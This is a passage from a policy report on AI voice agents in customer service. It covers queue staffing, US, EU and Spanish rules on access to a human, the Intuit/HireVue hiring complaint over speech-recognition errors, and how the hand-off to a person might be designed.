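Leaving also gets harder as the stakes rise. A restaurant customer who goes elsewhere loses a few minutes. A bank customer has to redirect a salary and regular payments, and may have to call the same voice agent to close the account. Someone waiting for a disability benefit has no other agency to call. Commonwealth Bank did reverse its job cuts, but it did so after its union went to a tribunal, and departing customers played no known part.

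### What happens to the backup when staff leave

Six minutes of work an hour costs little, but it doesn't justify scheduling a person. Once a manager drops the order-taker from the shift, whoever is making the food has to step in when the AI fails. A restaurant will at least have somebody there until machines do the cooking too.

A phone line has only as many people as the company pays to answer it, and waiting times rise sharply when there are slightly too few. The table uses the standard formula for queues and assumes that calls arrive at random, that they last six minutes on average, and that nobody hangs up while waiting.

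| Requests for a person per hour | Employees | Average wait | Answered within 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 9 | 0.4 minutes | 96% |
| 60 | 7 | 3.7 minutes | 63% |
| 80 | 9 | 3.9 minutes | 60% |
| 80 | 12 | 0.2 minutes | 98% |

Sixty six-minute calls an hour are enough work for six people, but the company needs nine to answer promptly because calls bunch together. A manager who sees three idle employees may be tempted to cut two of them.

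Better software makes this worse in one respect, because each call that still needs a person costs more to staff. If requests fall from 60 an hour to 10, the company needs three employees to answer 95% of them within three minutes, though there is only enough work for one. Each call then takes up 18 minutes of paid time, compared with 9 before. The few people who still need the backup by then are mostly those the software serves worst. An outsourcing firm that answers for several companies could avoid much of this cost by sharing staff.

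### US disability law

Rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) cover interactive voice response systems, the phone menus that callers navigate by speaking or pressing keys. The rules apply to public bodies under eCFR's *§ 35.161 Telecommunications* and to businesses under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). These systems must communicate effectively, in real time, with people who use aids such as text telephones and relay services. In a typical relay call, an operator reads the caller's typed words aloud and types back the reply.

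These rules are in force but date from the era of recorded menus. The 1991 regulations left automated systems to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies. The U.S. Department of Justice later wrote that relay users' continuing complaints suggested the FCC's rules weren't working, and it eventually extended its own rules to cover these systems. Those rules should also apply to voice agents. Relay calls have long pauses while someone types, so an agent that treats a short silence as the end of a sentence could break the rules.

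Neither rule gives callers a right to a person or limits recognition errors, and neither helps someone who has a strong accent but no disability. Businesses also have a general duty to communicate effectively with disabled customers, including at the drive-thru speaker, but a customer who sues under the federal law can win an order to change the business's practice, not damages.

A case against AT&T, which attorney Robin Springer describes in Speech Technology's *When IVRs Discriminate*, shows how hard enforcement can be. The company removed the keypad option from its phone menu, so callers could only speak. FCC rules apply to phone companies in place of the ADA and require at least one way to use the service without speech. Offering a live operator doesn't meet this requirement. California law also allowed damages of at least $4,000 for each offense.

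The plaintiff had a strong case, but AT&T's contract sent disputes to private arbitration, and the Supreme Court had upheld such clauses. The plaintiff could still choose between arbitration, where results are usually confidential, and small-claims court, where damages are capped and a plaintiff can't have a lawyer, and chose small claims. Springer thought the case "should have been a slam dunk" but said it wasn't.

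### US rules on language and discrimination

Callers who have accents or speak little English have to rely on civil rights law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars organizations that receive federal money from discriminating by race or national origin, and federal agencies long interpreted this as requiring reasonable help for people who speak little English. An executive order in 2000 told agencies to also provide such help in their own programs, which would include the Social Security phone line. President Trump revoked that order in March 2025.

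An error gap is also hard to challenge as discrimination because usually nobody intended it. Lawyers call an unintended harm to one group "disparate impact". Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, private plaintiffs haven't been able to sue over it under the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers federal funding. In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to make enforcing disparate-impact rules a low priority. A caller could still rely on some state laws, but nobody is known to have won a case over a voice agent's error gap.

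### Europe's accessibility and disclosure rules

The European Accessibility Act has applied since June 2025. It covers consumer banking, phone services, online shopping and parts of passenger transport, but not restaurants or benefits offices. If a covered service needs spoken input, the Act's criteria call for at least one way to use the service without speaking. A bank customer with severe dysarthria would benefit more from that option than from reaching a person, because listeners in the Dutch test misunderstood such speech about as often as the recognizers did. The option offers little to someone who speaks fluently with an unfamiliar accent. National authorities enforce the Act, but there is no well-known case of one applying it to a voice agent.

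The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people they are dealing with a machine. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the year's changes to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but left this duty unchanged. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) list customer-support voice assistants and AI hotlines among the systems covered. On a phone line, the notice can be a spoken statement at the start, and calling the software an "assistant" isn't enough, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*.

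The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI falls on the company that provides the system. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A company must give the notice even if an employee could step in. But the guidelines exclude employees who use AI tools to help them talk to customers, which probably exempts call centers that alter their workers' accents.

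A caller who knows they are talking to a machine can try shorter phrases or the keypad. But the duty to disclose this does not give callers a right to reach a person, and a company could comply even if its agent understood no one.

### Spain's right to a person

Spain has gone further with a customer-service law, printed in the state gazette as BOE's *Ley 10/2025* (2025), that bans automated answering as the only form of customer service. Companies may use bots, but customers must be able to ask for a person at any point in the conversation. Companies must answer 95% of these requests in under three minutes "on average", which lawyers may dispute because it mixes a percentage with a mean. They also can't cut off callers for having waited too long.

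The law took effect on December 28, 2025, and companies have until December 28, 2026 to comply, according to KPMG's *Regulación de los servicios de atención a la clientela (Ley 10/2025)* (2026). The preamble mentions six months, but the binding provision gives twelve. There are therefore no results yet.

The law covers water, energy, transport and postal companies of any size, and other consumer businesses that have at least 250 workers or pass a financial threshold. Banks and phone companies mainly follow their own sector's rules, which the law also amends. Callers aged 65 or over and those with disabilities get priority. Deaf callers can choose text messages or sign-language video, and the law names dysarthria in its requirement for messaging and video alternatives. If a customer disputes whether a company complied, the company has to prove that it did.

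The law still leaves out many of the people this report describes. It defines customer service as handling queries, complaints and problems, so it probably doesn't cover a voice agent that only takes burrito orders, although a complaint about an order would count. The law formally includes state agencies, but it applies to paid goods and services, and its preamble limits it to agencies acting as businesses. Someone chasing a missing pension payment therefore probably has no right under it to reach a person within three minutes.

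The three minutes start when the customer asks for a person. If the software mishears the request, the wait may never be counted, and the company's figures will look fine. Companies must publish audited results every year, and the audit must confirm that measurements are within 5% of the true value, but nothing requires separate results by accent or disability. A key that always reaches a person would solve most of this problem.

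### The US bill

The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from the Democrat Ruben Gallego and the Republican Jim Justice, would create a similar right. Call centers would have to disclose their location and any use of AI. Customers who asked would get an immediate transfer to a person in the United States, and the Federal Trade Commission would write and enforce the rules, according to Congress.wiki's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*. Companies that moved call centers abroad would go on a public list and lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans.

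The senators introduced the bill on July 29, 2025, and it went to the Commerce Committee. WTFVote's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* lists no later action. This Congress ends in early January 2027, so unless both chambers pass the bill within weeks, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The bill's aim of protecting American jobs may be a good one, but it can conflict with the aim of helping callers be understood. Justice says the bill "ensures people can talk to a real person who understands them". A caller who speaks mostly Spanish may find that person more easily in Bogotá than in Ohio, and callers who are hard to understand need a listener's skill more than they need the listener to be nearby. Slator's *US Senators Propose Bill Potentially Impacting Remote Interpreting* warns that the restrictions could also affect interpreters who work by phone.

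### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The best-known legal challenge over speech recognition errors comes from hiring. On March 19, 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Public Justice and others filed a complaint for D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (Public Justice, 2025). D.K. worked in customer service at Intuit, a financial software company, and had applied for a promotion. Intuit had her take an automated video interview on HireVue's software. She asked for captions written by a person so that she could follow the questions, and says she didn't get them. In her account for the ACLU of Florida, she says that after Intuit turned her down, she received feedback advising her to practice "active listening".

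The complaint, published by the ACLU (2025), alleges that HireVue's software relies on automatic speech recognition and probably scores deaf applicants and speakers of Native American English lower. It cites research in which several recognizers did ten times worse with deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers and got half the words wrong. Alexa did far better with short commands, but interview answers are open-ended, so the higher error rate may be closer to what D.K. faced.

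HireVue denied the allegations, according to New England Biz Law Update (2025). No ruling or settlement is publicly known, but the federal agency keeps such charges confidential, so the lack of public information is weak evidence about the merits.

D.K. could win without a ruling that companies are liable for recognition errors. Refusing captions to a deaf applicant may break the law however well the software transcribed her. The claim about errors is harder to prove. Her lawyers would have to show that the software got her words wrong and that this affected the decision, and the companies hold the records. But the complaint names both the employer and the supplier, and if the error claim succeeds against the supplier, vendors would have a reason to measure their error gaps, because they could no longer leave all the legal risk with their customers.

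A bank customer misheard by speech AI couldn't simply copy the complaint about the lost promotion, because that complaint relies partly on employment law, which doesn't protect customers. A lost promotion is also easier to value than forty minutes on the phone.

### Objections to a mandatory human option

Mitchell (2025) reports in *The Proposed US Bill to Mandate Human Customer Support* that industry analysts warn the Senate bill could cause more problems than it solves. One objection is cost, since a person costs dollars per call and software costs pennies. But apart from the cost of spare staff, a right to ask for a person costs the company money only when somebody uses it. If callers ask mainly when the software has failed, good software keeps that cost low. If most callers ask immediately, the cost is high, though that would also suggest that customers value a person more than the company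 assumed.

Longer queues are a more serious problem. In the queue example, if requests rise by a third and the number of employees stays at nine, the average wait grows from under half a minute to almost four minutes. Callers who couldn't use the software have to wait longer too, so a right without a time limit could leave them worse off. Spain's three-minute standard deals with this by forcing companies to hire, which brings back the cost.

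A human line could also become a second-class service, where callers with accents or impaired speech wait while everyone else gets an instant answer. Giving older and disabled callers priority reduces that risk, but many people whom the software misunderstands are neither older nor disabled. A company also has less reason to fix its software if it can send the callers it has most trouble understanding to a person. The FCC avoids this problem by refusing to accept a live operator as a substitute for an option that requires no speech.

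### Text, published error rates and automatic hand-off

Text channels and keypads cost little and help people whose speech neither software nor employees understand well, but they do not help callers who phone because they can't use a screen.

Publishing error rates by group wouldn't help current callers, but it would strengthen both markets and laws. Banks could compare suppliers, and customers with accents could compare banks. Lawyers would have evidence of a gap without having to obtain a company's records. Spain already has a system that could be used for this, since companies there must pay for an annual audit and post it online.

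Automatic hand-off transfers the caller to a person after a set number of failed attempts, so the caller doesn't have to know that a person is available or get the software to recognize the word "agent". The number of attempts allowed matters. In the earlier example of 1,000 calls, the software fails on 45 of the 900 calls from the group it understands well and 15 of the 100 from the other group. Suppose repeating the request works for 80% of failures in the larger group and 20% in the smaller one.

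| Hand-off after | Transfers, larger group | Transfers, smaller group | Extra attempts by callers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 failed attempt | 45 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 failed attempts | 9 | 12 | 60 |
| 3 failed attempts | 2 | 10 | 81 |

Transferring after one failure sends 60 callers to employees. Allowing one repeat cuts that to 21, and almost all the callers who avoid a transfer are people for whom repeating works. Allowing a second repeat prevents only about 10 more transfers, and most of the callers still transferred are in the smaller group and have by then failed three times.

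For a food order, asking the caller to repeat themselves once is therefore a sensible limit. An identity check should transfer the caller to an employee after the first failure, well before the caller is locked out. With the caller's permission, a company could also record that software has failed them before and send their next call straight to an employee.

None of this works unless the software can detect its own failures. An empty transcript, a rejected account number or a caller repeating the same phrase is easy to detect. A plausible but wrong transcript, such as "Two chicken burritos and sour cream", is harder to detect, so the software also has to read the order back and treat any objection, even one it can't make out, as a failed attempt.
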